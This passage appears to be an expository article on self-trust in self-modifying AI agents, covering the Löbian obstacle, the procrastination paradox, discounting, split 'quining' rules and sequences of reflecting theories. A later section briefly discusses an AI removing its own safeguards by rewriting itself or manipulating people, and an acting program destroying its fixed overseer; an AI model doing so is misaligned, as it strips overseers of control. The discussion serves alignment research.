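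The checker accepts the proof and the agent waits. The suggester is a deterministic program and always receives the same observation, so it produces the same proof at every later step. The checker has no error to catch, since each line of the proof follows from the axioms. A less capable suggester would do better, because if it failed to find the proof, the agent would follow its fallback policy and press the button.

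The proof uses only the schema's instance for the sentence V(wait) ≥ 1, so a cautious designer who added that instance alone would get the same behaviour.

### A recursion with no base case

When the program waits at every step, the second definition reduces to V(wait) = V(wait), which is true whether V(wait) is 1, 0 or one half. The two definitions are consistent with the agent's conclusion that waiting is worth 1 because they leave out the fact that a button nobody ever presses is worth nothing.

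Programmers call this kind of mistake a recursion with no base case. The rule n! = n × (n − 1)! reduces 3! to 2!, then to 1!, then to 0!, and stops there only because a separate rule sets 0! to 1. Without that rule, the calculation would continue to −1 and −2 and never return an answer. Similarly, the agent's claim that the button will get pressed rests on the next step's claim, which rests on the claim after that. Each inference is valid, but there is no step at which the agent presses the button.

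The endless line of agents that could continue, quit or explode also relied on a circular argument, but those agents made the proof's conclusion true by acting on it. With the button, acting on the proof makes its conclusion false. An agent that proves the button will be pressed later has no reason to press it now, and neither does any later self that finds the same proof.

### A deadline of three steps

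Now suppose the button stops working after step 3. The agent also uses the countdown of theories described earlier, in which each theory contains the reflection schema for the one below. It reasons in T₂ at step 1, in T₁ at step 2 and in T₀, which is ZFC, at step 3. At step 3 pressing is still worth 1, but waiting is now worth 0. It is easiest to work backward from there:

- **Step 3:** To wait, the agent would need a proof in T₀ that 0 ≥ 1. If T₀ is consistent, there is no such proof, so the agent presses.
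- **Step 2:** T₁ proves that the agent will either press at step 3 or have a proof in T₀ that 0 ≥ 1. Because T₁ contains the schema for T₀, the second case would make 0 ≥ 1 true, which arithmetic rules out. T₁ therefore proves that the agent will press at step 3, and waiting at step 2 is worth 1.
- **Step 1:** T₂ proves that at step 2 the agent will either press or have a proof in T₁ that waiting is worth at least 1. T₂ contains the schema for T₁, so it can infer that this is true. Waiting at step 1 is therefore worth at least 1 too.

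If the suggester proposes waiting whenever it can justify doing so, the agent waits twice and presses the button at step 3. At step 1 it uses the same argument as the endless procrastinator, but here the chain of claims ends at a step where waiting is worth 0.

The deadline does not make the self-trusting theory safe. That theory proves everything, including 0 ≥ 1, so a suggester that found the proof could make the agent wait at step 3 too. The countdown works even without the deadline. If the button works forever and the agent stays in ZFC once it gets there, the agent presses the button because it has no lower theory left to trust.

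A deadline also has drawbacks. An agent with a million steps may use nearly all of them, because its rule treats pressing now and pressing at the last moment as equally good. And for many goals, the designers would have to pick the deadline arbitrarily.

### Why an agent that uses ZFC presses the button

An agent that reasons in plain ZFC at every step can't complete the proof that waiting is fine. It derives □(V(wait) ≥ 1) in the third line but has no schema for removing the box. It therefore follows its fallback policy, presses the button at the first step and achieves its goal. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. They warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

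This protection holds however clever the agent's suggester is. If T is consistent, the agent must press the button at the first step. Let V(wait) be 1 if the agent presses the button at some later step and 0 if it never does. Suppose the agent waits at the first step. Then it has a proof in T that it will press later. But running its program once takes a finite calculation, which T can reproduce, so T proves that the agent waits at the first step. T also proves that the situation repeats exactly, so it proves that the agent waits at every step and never presses. This contradicts the first proof, so T would be inconsistent.

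The protection depends on the fallback policy, though. Here the fallback is to press, so an agent that distrusts its later self does the right thing. With the registers, the fallback was to lock them, and the same distrust cost the agent 20 dollars. If the button agent's fallback were to leave the button alone, it could wait forever without proving anything, unless its suggester happened to propose pressing.

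### Theories that are consistent but wrong

The argument that an agent with a consistent theory will press the button assumes that the agent uses the same theory at every step. An agent could instead move through an endless sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each containing the reflection schema for the next. The numbering runs in the opposite direction from the countdown, so there is no last theory. No theory in the sequence contains its own reflection schema, so Löb's theorem does not apply directly. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had found such a sequence in which every theory is consistent but none is sound.

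Suppose the agent reasons in Tₙ at step n, and waits if Tₙ proves that it will press the button at some later step. Tₙ can prove that at step n + 1 the agent will either press the button or have a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that it will press it later still. Since Tₙ includes the assumption that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, Tₙ proves that the agent will press the button at some step after n. This works for every n, so the agent never presses the button, and every theory in the sequence has proved something false.

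For any particular step, T₀ can prove that the agent waits at that step, yet it also proves that the agent presses at some step. A contradiction would follow only if T₀ could combine the separate results into the single statement that the agent waits at every step, and in a consistent sequence it can't. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" avoids contradiction in the same way.

Yudkowsky wrote up the paradox in a technical note, *The Procrastination Paradox*. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists it among the results of a workshop held that December. Fallenstein and Soares report that the note uses a formal version of the argument to show what is wrong with one attempt to avoid the Löbian obstacle.

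In a note from the same workshop, Fallenstein describes a sequence of sound theories that allows trust only in some kinds of statement. This works for a goal such as "do not destroy the world" but not for the goal of eventually pressing a button. If an agent destroys the world, it does so at a particular time, so a finite calculation could in principle expose the mistaken proof. But an agent that never presses the button makes no mistake at any particular time, because it could always still press it at the next step.

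### Probabilities and reflective oracles

The procrastination paradox can also arise when agents use probabilities instead of proofs. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a probabilistic logic partly to get around the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein showed in 2014 that the paradox occurs in it. Fallenstein and Soares describe the result as almost the same as for proof-based systems. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) cites this work as evidence that such obstacles are more than a quirk of formal logic.

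Jessica Taylor found another version, for agents that consult a reflective oracle. This is a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even when that program consults the oracle itself. Taylor considers an endless line of agents, one for each time step. Let Aᵢ be the event that agent i presses the button, and Bᵢ the event that agent i or a later agent does. The set-up has two rules:

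- Agent i must press if the probability of Bᵢ₊₁ is less than 1. Otherwise it may do either.
- Bᵢ has the same probability as "Aᵢ or Bᵢ₊₁".

Every Bᵢ must therefore have probability 1. Suppose some Bᵢ had a lower probability. Then Bᵢ₊₁ would too, since Bᵢ happens whenever Bᵢ₊₁ does. Agent i would then have to press, which would give Bᵢ probability 1, a contradiction. So the oracle has to report that someone will certainly press the button. But the rules put no such condition on the individual agents, and the oracle can consistently report that every Aᵢ has probability 0, in which case nobody presses.

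The recursion has no base case, so a program that computed Bᵢ directly would have to compute Bᵢ₊₁, then Bᵢ₊₂, and would never finish. Taylor's program finishes because it queries the oracle for the probability instead. But the oracle's answers only have to be consistent with each other, so at every step it can assign probability 1 to someone acting later.

No real machine faces infinitely many steps, and many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems, so there is fair reason not to expect this exact failure in practice. But even when the steps never end, people see at once that the button will be pressed only if someone presses it. A theory of self-trust that doesn't account for this leaves out part of how people reason, and it is hard to know where else the omission will matter.

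### Discounting the future

A deadline ends the chain of claims abruptly. Discounting weakens it gradually, by making later results count for less. Suppose pressing the button is worth 10 per cent less for each step of delay:

V(press) = 1

V(wait) = 0.9 × V(whatever the program does at the next step)

No action is worth more than 1, so waiting is worth at most 0.9. The agent can prove this without knowing anything about its later self, and it presses at once. Discounting also settles the value that the original definitions left open. If the program always waits, then V(wait) = 0.9 × V(wait), and only 0 satisfies that equation. After 44 steps less than 1 per cent of the original value is left, so an endless series of postponements can no longer look as good as pressing. (Fallenstein and Soares also use a discounted sum to extend trust through an endless series of theories.)

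The risk of a breakdown can have the same effect without any change to the goal. If the machine has a 1 per cent chance of failing before the next step, and a broken machine never presses the button, waiting is worth at most 0.99. The pure form of the paradox arises only if the machine is certain to survive.

Neither remedy works if the reward for pressing grows fast enough. If the reward rises by 20 per cent a step and is discounted by 10 per cent a step, each step of delay multiplies its discounted value by 1.08. Waiting another step is then always better, so an agent that always takes the better option never presses. Without discounting, even a reward with an upper limit can have the same effect. If pressing at step n is worth 1 − ½ⁿ, waiting one more step is always slightly better.

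People sometimes call these cases procrastination paradoxes too, but here the agent fails because its goal has no best time to press, not because of Löb's theorem or trust in later proofs. It can still do well by settling for a value close to the limit. In the last example, pressing at step 7 already gives more than 99 per cent of the limit. With the original button, pressing immediately is as good as anything the agent can do, so it fails only because of its reasoning.

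A more basic drawback of discounting is that it changes the agent's goal. The original agent did not care when the button got pressed. An agent that discounts by 10 per cent a step would prefer a 91 per cent chance of success now to certain success at the next step.

For some goals this matters a great deal. Taylor thought that discounting could probably repair the version with reflective oracles, but was unsure whether it was desirable. Taylor asked whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually dies could be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely, provided it lasts long enough. Discounting at any fixed rate implies that it could. At 1 per cent a year, everything after the first thousand years carries about 0.004 per cent of the total weight. If every year of civilisation is equally good in itself, the agent would accept its end after 1,000 years if that made the earlier years better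 by one part in 20,000.

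## Can a designer build the trust in, so that the agent need not prove it?

An agent that merely continues to exist seems to have an easy answer to the Löbian obstacle. Its designers built it to reason in T and act on what it proves, so it can keep doing that without justifying it. People seem to manage in much the same way, since hardly anyone checks that their thinking will be reliable tomorrow.

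Designers can't build this trust in as an axiom. Fallenstein and Soares grant that it seems reasonable to let an agent trust future versions that use the same proof system, T, but adding an axiom that says so makes T inconsistent. Designers can instead leave T alone and change which proofs the agent needs before it acts. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it limits only what T can prove.

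### One rule for the world and another for the self

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a rule with two parts. Before an outward action, such as starting a pump, the agent still needs a proof that the action leads to the goal or to the null outcome. Before a change to its own program, it needs only a proof that the new program follows the same two-part rule. Write R(q) for "program q follows the rule". In the notation used so far, the agent may

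do b only if T ⊢ b → (G ∨ ∅)

install q only if T ⊢ R(q)

where R(q) stands for two conditions:

for every outward action b, if q does b, then □(b → (G ∨ ∅))

for every program r, if q installs r, then □R(r).

R appears in its own definition, because a program follows the rule only if it also passes the rule on. Gödel's diagonal lemma makes such definitions possible, and it also supplied the sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem. Programmers call a program that reproduces its own text a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, and researchers in this field call it "quining" when an agent's rule quotes itself.

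An agent that stays the same in effect installs its present program p again. To do so it has to prove R(p), which is easy:

1. By reading p, T proves that p does an outward action b only after its checker has accepted a proof of b → (G ∨ ∅). So if p does b, then □(b → (G ∨ ∅)).
2. In the same way, T proves that p installs a program r only after its checker has accepted a proof of R(r). So if p installs r, then □R(r).
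3. These are the two conditions in R(p), so T ⊢ R(p).

Under the original rule, the agent would have to get from □(b → (G ∨ ∅)) to b → (G ∨ ∅), which requires the reflection schema. Under the modified rule, the condition it has to prove already contains the box, so it doesn't need to remove it. The agent can therefore renew its program every day forever without moving to a weaker theory each time.

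The proof of R(p) doesn't show that p is safe, because it also works in unsound theories, such as PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". An agent built on that theory would renew itself just as readily as one built on ZFC. The designers can establish p's safety from outside T by assuming that T is sound. Every program that p installs then also satisfies R, and every outward action any of these programs takes leads to the goal or to the null outcome. The agent can't make this argument itself, because the argument assumes that T is sound.

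A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* has a similar worry about built-in rules of thumb, such as a rule for when to gather more information. The commenter accepts that a sophisticated agent may keep using them, but hopes it does so because it has reason to think they work, "not because they are built into your nature".

The split rule also doesn't prevent procrastination. If the button agent waits, its program stays the same, so it needs only a proof of R(p), and it can wait at every step. T remains consistent throughout. The agent never claims to have shown that the button will get pressed, because the rule for changes to itself doesn't mention results.

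### Earlier proposals

Yudkowsky sketched a split of this kind in the 2004 exchange about the Gödel machine. To replace its proof checker, the machine would only have to prove that the old checker accepts every proof the new one accepts. Any other change would have to raise expected utility, assuming the checker is correct. Under this scheme, some parts of the machine, such as the connection between the checker and the rest, could never change. This weakened Schmidhuber's claim that the machine can rewrite all of itself.

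Yudkowsky was not satisfied with this. He wanted an AI that could weigh the merits of classical mathematics against those of intuitionistic mathematics, which rejects some classical forms of proof. Under the 2004 test, a machine could give up those forms of proof but could never take them up again, whatever it learned.

Wei Dai thought the split was unnecessary. He argued that designers could choose axioms that let the machine prove a new checker is an improvement only by proving that it accepts the same proofs faster. Dai admitted that such a machine would miss many improvements and could not repair mistakes in its own axioms. Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do this, since he had never come across a formal system for proving things about expected utility.

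Wei Dai suggested that the machine need only prove that two provers accept the same theorems. Years later, a commenter on *AI reflection problem* pointed out a gap in this suggestion. If the machine judges actions on the assumption that it is consistent, it can copy its theorem prover. But it can't copy the decision rule that let it do so, because it can't prove that actions that are good on that assumption are also good without it. The quining rule closes this gap by including itself among the things a new program must preserve.

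Fallenstein's forum post *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012) then introduced a game for testing such ideas. The player starts with one point. In each round an opponent called Quirrell presents a program, and the player can take the winnings, double the score and go on, or self-destruct and lose everything. From the second round on, the program from the previous round makes the player's choice. The player should therefore double only if the new program will never self-destruct, will never accept a program that self-destructs, and so on.

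If the programs use a countdown of theories, the doubling stops when the levels run out. A quining program can recognise its own text and keep doubling for as long as Quirrell presents it with an exact copy. Fallenstein did not think this would help anyone write interesting self-modifying programs, since it works only for such copies.

Wei Dai answered with a more flexible program. It accepts a new program p if it can prove that, whatever program q Quirrell presents next, p will not self-destruct and will double only if some version of Wei Dai's program would double too. The versions differ in how many theorems they examine before giving up, so the program can accept a version of itself that searches much further, or one rewritten to run faster. It never has to prove directly that p is safe, only that p accepts no program that all the versions would reject, and it can do this without proving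 that its theory is consistent.

This made Fallenstein less sure that quining was useless, though still doubtful that it was useful. Requiring a successor to do nothing the agent wouldn't do seems limiting if the agent wants the successor to be better than itself. The requirement doesn't limit an agent that keeps its program.

### Where the self ends

In the comments on *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Yudkowsky objected that all the quining approaches he and Herreshoff had considered treated "modify self" and "do something in environment" as different kinds of decision. The designer then has to draw a line between the agent and the world, and the agent trusts the same computation more on one side than on the other. Yudkowsky pointed out that such an agent can't use ordinary actions to build a copy of itself out of transistors, because the copy would not get the extra trust.

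The same difficulty arises when the agent buys a second computer to run its own program on. If ordering and wiring up the computer counts as an outward action, the agent has to prove that doing so leads to the goal or to the null outcome, and the Löbian obstacle returns in full. The designer could instead count the purchase as a change to the agent itself. But then the agent has to show only that the new computer will follow the rule, and it could spend all its money on computers without considering whether it can afford them.

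An agent can also rewrite itself through an outward action. A robot could replace its program by loading new software, or by opening its case with its arm and swapping a memory chip. The result is the same, but the split rule applies a different test to each method. A commenter on *AI reflection problem* noticed the same "weird asymmetry" in the Gödel machine, which will sometimes turn itself into a program through its self-improvement module but not replace itself with that program by any other means.

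An agent that never modifies itself and never buys a computer can ignore much of this. It still has to draw the line, because it keeps running after each outward action, and the result may depend on what it does next. For example, the registers with hundred-digit numbers start out open, so today's agent can leave them alone, keep its program and read the screen tomorrow. The split rule allows this because the agent only has to prove R(p).

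Now suppose the registers start out locked, and the agent has to pull a lever today to use them tomorrow. Pulling the lever is an outward action, so the agent has to prove that it will not lead to a loss. That depends on the numbers it writes tomorrow, so the agent again has to prove that its future reasoning can be trusted. Yet once the lever is pulled, tomorrow's situation is the same as if the registers had never been locked, with the same screen and the same program. The built-in trust covers the agent's decision to carry on but not its preparations for doing so, and most long plans consist largely of preparations.

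Even when the rule lets the agent leave the registers open, it gives the agent no reason to prefer this to locking them. The agent may do either, and it can't prove that one is better.

The boundary is also hard to place inside an agent with a fixed program. One commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* wrote that any agent that takes in information is "implicitly self-modifying all the time". Another tried to separate a machine's fixed table of instructions from the contents of its memory, but a universal computer reads its programs from memory, so changing the contents can change everything it does. The agent might write a useful shortcut in its memory or on a sheet of paper that it will read tomorrow. Either could have the same effect on its later choices, though only the paper is clearly part of the outside world.

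### A belief in soundness outside the logic

The forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* (2021) argues that agents can have the trust they need as long as they don't try to state it in T. A formal theory consists of symbols and rules for handling them, and whether its conclusions are true depends on how the symbols are linked to the agent's surroundings. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling can reason without error and still be wrong about the game. No agent can rule out such mistakes by reasoning alone, and the post compares this limit to David Hume's problem of induction.

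On this view, any agent that acts on its conclusions already believes that its logic is sound. It holds this belief outside the logic and is not certain of it. It tests the belief against experience, and revises the logic or its interpretation when they fail. Because the belief applies to every proof in T, whoever produced it, the agent can rely on proofs by a subordinate or by its later self as it relies on its own.

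A critic in the comments replied that this only produces a stronger system, T₁, which is T plus the belief that T is sound. An agent that uses T₁ can trust agents that use T, but it can't trust agents that share its extra belief, so it can't trust itself. The critic also asked what the agent does differently. If the belief never affects its reasoning, the agent faces the same obstacle as before.

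The author answered that both agents could reason in T₁ but accept only proofs in T. The second agent's other beliefs would then not matter, as long as its proofs in T were valid. The critic saw two ways to read this. If only the second agent is restricted to T, the first has merely built something weaker than itself. If the first agent is under the same restriction, it can't justify handing over the task, because doing so requires a proof in T₁. Either way, the agent endorses only a weaker part of the logic it uses.

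The author accepted this as a restatement of Löb's theorem but denied that it was an obstacle. The author argued that people trust their own reasoning, so a definition of trust under which an agent can't trust itself must be faulty. The author saw whether the second agent will then act well on its proofs as a separate problem.

That last step concedes too much. Today's agent has to decide whether to lock the registers, and a belief that tomorrow's proofs will be true is useful only if it can affect that decision. But the critic's dilemma also leaves out an option. Suppose the agent requires a proof in T before writing numbers, and a proof in T₁ before leaving the registers open. T₁ proves that the agent will never write numbers without a proof in T, and therefore that it will never write numbers that lose money. Leaving the registers open loses no money in itself, so T₁ proves that it is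 safe to do so today and on every later day. The later self is no weaker than today's, since both use the same two theories for the same purposes.

This arrangement gives the belief in soundness a definite use, but it is another split rule. If the registers start out locked and pulling the lever counts as an ordinary action, the agent must prove in T that pulling it is safe, which it can't do. The designer could allow proofs in T₁ for the lever too, but in general someone would have to decide in advance which of the agent's actions have results that depend on its later proofs.

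Much later, the critic withdrew part of the objection. The critic now thought it had been wrong to insist on a definition of trust that forces the obstacle, when the 2013 paper had said only that Löb's theorem naively seems to present one. The critic still did not understand how the author's proposal was meant to work.

### A fixed top level

A designer might also fix the agent's top level permanently and let the lower levels change. A commenter on *AI reflection problem* described a simple version. The program that acts in the world, O, starts out doing nothing. The top level is a program, M, that nobody can modify and that searches through proofs. When M proves that another program would achieve higher expected utility than O, it replaces O with that program and keeps searching. It stops if it proves that the current O is optimal. The commenter expected M to find many easy improvements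 without running into Löb's theorem, and saw little reason to make M modifiable too, since M can always install a program that modifies itself.

Fixing M is not enough to remove the obstacle, because an agent that never changes its program is fixed at every level and still has to rely on its later proofs. M avoids the obstacle only if it compares programs as though it will never replace them again. That forecast is wrong, as AIXI's assumption about its future choices would be in a physical machine. If T is sound and M keeps working, the forecast underestimates how well M will do, because each later replacement is an improvement. But it also makes M short-sighted. A program that only leaves the registers open earns nothing by itself, so M has no reason to prefer it to one that locks them, even if M would find the right numbers tomorrow.

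The commenter conceded that M, like AIXI, treats programs as if they were outside the universe, so O might destroy M's hardware "with its mining claws". Another commenter asked whether M would then have to reason about itself and about what O might do to it. The scheme's designer agreed, and called this family of questions the most important that nobody knew how to answer.

A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* proposed fixing the agent's goal and its methods of thinking and deciding, and letting only its beliefs change. Such an agent could not overwrite all its beliefs with the digits of pi, even if it came to believe that it should. The commenter admitted that the same restriction might keep the agent from becoming very intelligent, and that a fixed goal has meaning only in light of beliefs that can change.

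A fixed level is also a safeguard that the agent may have reasons to remove. Demski and colleagues argue that designers must ensure an AI has no motive to remove its safeguards, whether by rewriting itself or by manipulating people. Locking the code prevents only the most direct way of removing them.

After Demski invited collaborators to work on tiling, a reader suggested a modern form of the proposal, in which the top level of a learning algorithm stays fixed while the system it trains becomes very powerful. This might make it easier to prove, or at least to argue, that the system will end up with desirable properties, and full self-modification could wait. Demski replied that the Löbian approach no longer held much interest, because results about probabilistic agents looked strong enough and relied on less suspicious techniques. It also seemed better to Demski to prove that the system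 as a whole has certain safety properties and will keep them than to prove that every action is safe.

Demski doubted that the fixed level would constrain what develops beneath it. If nobody understands the algorithm that a system has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. Knowing what the learning would eventually converge to does not help much, because an interesting system takes too long to converge. The reader thought that a good enough guarantee for the whole system would imply that such inner agents were too constrained to improve themselves, but doubted that people could learn to train systems that well within two decades.

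## Which formal systems let an agent trust itself without end?

A finite descending sequence of theories lets an agent trust its later self only until the sequence ends. To remove this limit, designers can number the theories upward, so that there is always a next one, or keep a single theory and change what the agent has to prove about its actions. With either method, the agent can run the same program forever. With the first method, the program keeps a step counter n and, at step n, accepts only proofs in Tₙ.

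### Why the obvious sequence collapses

The simplest recipe for an endless sequence gives each theory the reflection schema for the next:

Tₙ = PA together with □ₙ₊₁φ → φ, for every φ

where □ₙ₊₁ stands for provability in Tₙ₊₁. The recipe looks circular, because it defines each theory in terms of a later one. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, writes up a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits it.

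No theory in this sequence contains its own schema, but all of them are inconsistent. Let E be the sentence "at least one theory in the sequence is consistent".

1. The schema's instance for 0 = 1 tells T₀ that T₁ is consistent. So T₀ proves E.
2. Now reason in PA with E as an extra axiom. By E, some theory Tₘ is consistent.
3. Tₘ proves that Tₘ₊₁ is consistent, so Tₘ proves E.
4. Tₘ is consistent, contains PA and proves E. So PA with the axiom E is consistent.
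5. PA with the axiom E has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it is inconsistent, and so is T₀, which contains it.

The same argument works from any other starting point, as long as PA proves, in a single statement, that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, recount a theorem of Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay that if PA proves such a statement about a computable sequence of theories, at least one of them is inconsistent.

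An agent cannot avoid the problem by arranging its theories in a circle. Suppose it has seven theories, one for each day of the week, and each proves the next day's theory consistent. Łełyk and Walsh point out that the first theory could chain these proofs together and prove its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent. The forum post *Waterfall Truth Predicates* shows that an endless series of truth definitions, each covering sentences that mention later ones, implies the collapsing sequence above.

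### Herreshoff's condition

Herreshoff repaired the sequence by adding a condition, which appears in the 2013 paper with Yudkowsky. It concerns ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Let C(n) be the statement "no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF". The new recipe is

Tₙ = PA together with C(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ), for every φ.

Suppose ZF is consistent, as mathematicians generally believe. For any particular n, PA can prove C(n) by checking the numbers up to n. Tₙ therefore proves every instance of the schema for Tₙ₊₁, and the agent can justify continuing at every step. But PA cannot prove the single statement that C(n) holds for all n, because that would amount to proving ZF consistent. PA therefore cannot prove that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent, so line 3 of the collapse fails.

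The proof that the new theories are consistent works in ZF and starts by supposing that ZF is inconsistent. Let n be the first number that codes a contradiction. From n onward the condition is false, so Tₙ adds nothing to PA. Tₙ₋₁ then adds only the schema for PA, Tₙ₋₂ adds the schema for Tₙ₋₁, and so on up to T₀. The infinite sequence therefore reduces to a finite one that ends in PA, and ZF can prove that every theory in such a finite sequence is consistent. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

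Suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZF could then prove that T₀ is inconsistent, and from this prove that ZF is consistent, which by Gödel's theorem would make ZF inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. Each later theory is then consistent because the one before it is. For example, T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent. If T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ could prove that too, and so T₀ would be inconsistent.

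Albert Visser had already described a sequence with these properties in 1988. Łełyk and Walsh's version of his proof uses the same test for contradictions in ZF.

This trust gives the agent a false belief, since every theory in the sequence proves that ZF is inconsistent. If we add to T₀ the axiom that ZF is consistent, then PA with this axiom can prove that C(n) holds for every n. It can therefore prove that each theory in the sequence has the schema for the next, which is what the collapse needed. (The sentence E has to be a little stronger this time, saying that ZF is consistent and that some theory in the sequence is compatible with every true statement of the form "for all x, a checkable property holds".) T₀ with the new axiom is therefore inconsistent, so T₀ alone refutes the axiom.

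At every step, the agent can confirm that no contradiction in ZF has turned up yet, but it can also prove that one will turn up later. In effect, it mistakes its endless sequence for a finite one of unknown length. Because it always expects a last step, it can put off pressing the button forever even though its theories are consistent. The false belief could also affect its behaviour elsewhere. If someone offered a prize for a contradiction in ZF, the agent could prove that a long enough search would win it, and might devote all its computing power to a search that never ends.

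### Fallenstein's sound sequence

The sequence that Fallenstein worked out with Paul Christiano at the December 2013 workshop avoids false beliefs by asking for less trust. It replaces the schema with a single claim of consistency:

Tₙ = PA together with Z(n) → "Tₙ₊₁ is consistent"

where Z(n) means that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Almost the same argument as for Herreshoff's sequence shows that these theories are consistent if ZFC is. Since Tₙ₊₁ is in fact consistent, the axiom that Tₙ adds to PA is true, and so every theory in the sequence is sound.

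Consistency is a weak property, but it is enough to justify trust in statements of the form "for all times t, P(t)", where a finite calculation can settle P(t) for each t. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves such a statement and the statement is false. Then P(t) fails for some t, and Tₙ₊₁ can prove this by calculation, so it also disproves the statement. That would make Tₙ₊₁ inconsistent, but Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. So Tₙ proves that if Tₙ₊₁ proves the statement, the statement is true.

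"The tank never overflows" has this form if the agent can calculate what happens to the tank up to any given time. An agent with this goal can justify keeping its program at every step. This justification doesn't cover the goal of eventually pressing a button, which doesn't have this form. Łełyk and Walsh report that Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay had already shown that there can be an endless computable sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next consistent. Fallenstein connected a sequence of this kind with the actions of an agent.

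Each theory in the sequence proves everything that the next one does, so T₀ contains all the others. The agent still needs the later theories, because T₀ justifies relying on a later self that uses T₁ but not on one that uses T₀. If the existence of a stronger theory were a reason not to use a weaker one, nobody could use any sound theory, because adding the claim that the theory is consistent always produces a stronger one.

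The agent loses some theorems each time it moves from Tₙ to Tₙ₊₁. For example, Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove about itself. But by one common measure of strength, the theories cannot keep getting weaker forever. Logicians look at how powerful a form of induction a theory can justify and assign it an ordinal, a kind of number that extends counting past the finite. The ordinals of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on can never rise, and no sequence of ordinals can fall forever, so from some point on they are all equal. Fallenstein conjectured that they all equal the ordinal of PA.

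### Fitting a discounted sum into the permitted form

Unlike an agent with a simple goal such as "never let the tank overflow", an agent that compares expected utilities has to prove that one infinite sum is at least as large as another, which no finite calculation can settle directly. Fallenstein and Soares show how to rewrite the comparison so that Fallenstein's sequence covers it, provided the agent discounts the future.

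Let EU(o, a, t) be the expected utility, between 0 and 1, that the agent receives t steps from now if it observes o and takes action a. Let γₜ be the weight the agent gives to that step, and suppose the weights add up to a finite total. The agent has to prove

Σ γₜ · EU(o, a, t) ≥ Σ γₜ · EU(o, f(o), t)

where both sums run over all future steps and f is the fallback policy. The rewritten version says that for all numbers of steps S and S′,

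Σ(t ≤ S) γₜ · EU(o, a, t) + Σ(t > S) γₜ ≥ Σ(t ≤ S′) γₜ · EU(o, f(o), t).

The left side counts the utility from action a for S steps, then assumes the maximum utility of 1 at every later step. The right side counts only the fallback's utility up to step S′. The left side is therefore at least the true value of a, and the right side is at most the true value of the fallback. So if the original inequality holds, the new one holds for every S and S′.

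The converse also holds. Suppose a is worth 0.01 less than the fallback. Once the agent looks far enough ahead that the remaining weights add up to less than 0.005, each side of the new inequality is within 0.005 of the true value it estimates, so the inequality fails. Similarly, any shortfall, however small, makes the inequality fail after finitely many steps.

For example, suppose the weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to 1. The fallback earns a utility of 0.5 at every step, and a useless action earns 0. After two steps, the remaining weights add up to ¼, so the useless action can be worth at most 0.25. The fallback has already earned ½ × 0.5 + ¼ × 0.5 = 0.375. The inequality fails for these two steps, so the agent can reject the action without considering later steps.

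Each instance needs only a finite calculation, because the weights after step S add up to the known total minus the weights so far. The utilities, the weights and their total must be rational numbers that a program can compute. The whole comparison now has the form "for all S and S′, a checkable property holds", so an agent using Tₙ can prove that if its later self proves the comparison in Tₙ₊₁, the comparison is true. Fallenstein and Soares state that this extends their original derivation to an unlimited number of later selves, though they omit the details. The method fails for an agent that cares equally about every future step, because the weights then have no finite total and the estimate of the left side never becomes low enough to be useful.

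### How much trust an endless sequence can carry

Fallenstein's sequence covers statements with a single "for all" in front of a checkable property. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, found how complex the statements can get before such sequences become impossible. The table below lists four kinds of trust. The first three rows show whether a program can generate an endless sequence of theories in which each theory is right about statements of the given kind and proves that the next theory is also right about them.

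| Kind of statement | Example | Endless computable sequence? |
|---|---|---|
| For every t, a checkable property holds | The tank never overflows | Yes, even with sound theories |
| For every x there is a y with a checkable property | Every request gets an answer | Yes |
| For every x there is a y such that, for every z, a checkable property holds | Every leak eventually gets repaired and never returns | No |
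| Every statement of arithmetic | | Only if the theories prove some falsehoods, as Herreshoff's do |

Pakhomov and Walsh's sequence for the second row also relies on a false axiom. Each theory in the sequence asserts that IΣ₂, a fragment of PA, proves that some program halts when the program never halts. This is false because IΣ₂ is sound. But the false axiom is of a more complex kind, and no false statement of the second kind follows from it.

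The second row also covers "the button gets pressed at some time", so an agent using this sequence could in principle rely on a later self to press the button without procrastinating forever. Suppose the agent searches a limited number of proofs at each step, waits if it finds a proof in Tₙ that it will press later, and otherwise presses. Every theory in the sequence is right about such claims, so whenever the agent waits, it will press later. It can't find such a proof at every step, because then it would never press and the proofs would be wrong. At some step, the proof must therefore be too long for it to find, and the agent presses.

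An argument much like the one that ruled out the naive sequence proves the impossibility in the third row. Let D be the claim that a computable sequence of the third kind exists, and assume D.

1. Remove T₀ from the sequence. Each remaining theory still proves that the next is right. This fact has the form "for every n there is a proof", which is the form in the second row.
2. T₀ is compatible with every true statement of that form. If it refuted one, it would have proved a falsehood simple enough to count as a statement of the third kind, and T₀ is right about those.
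3. T₀ also proves that T₁ is right about statements of the third kind. So T₀ is compatible with the claim that the shortened sequence is itself a sequence of the required kind, and therefore with D.

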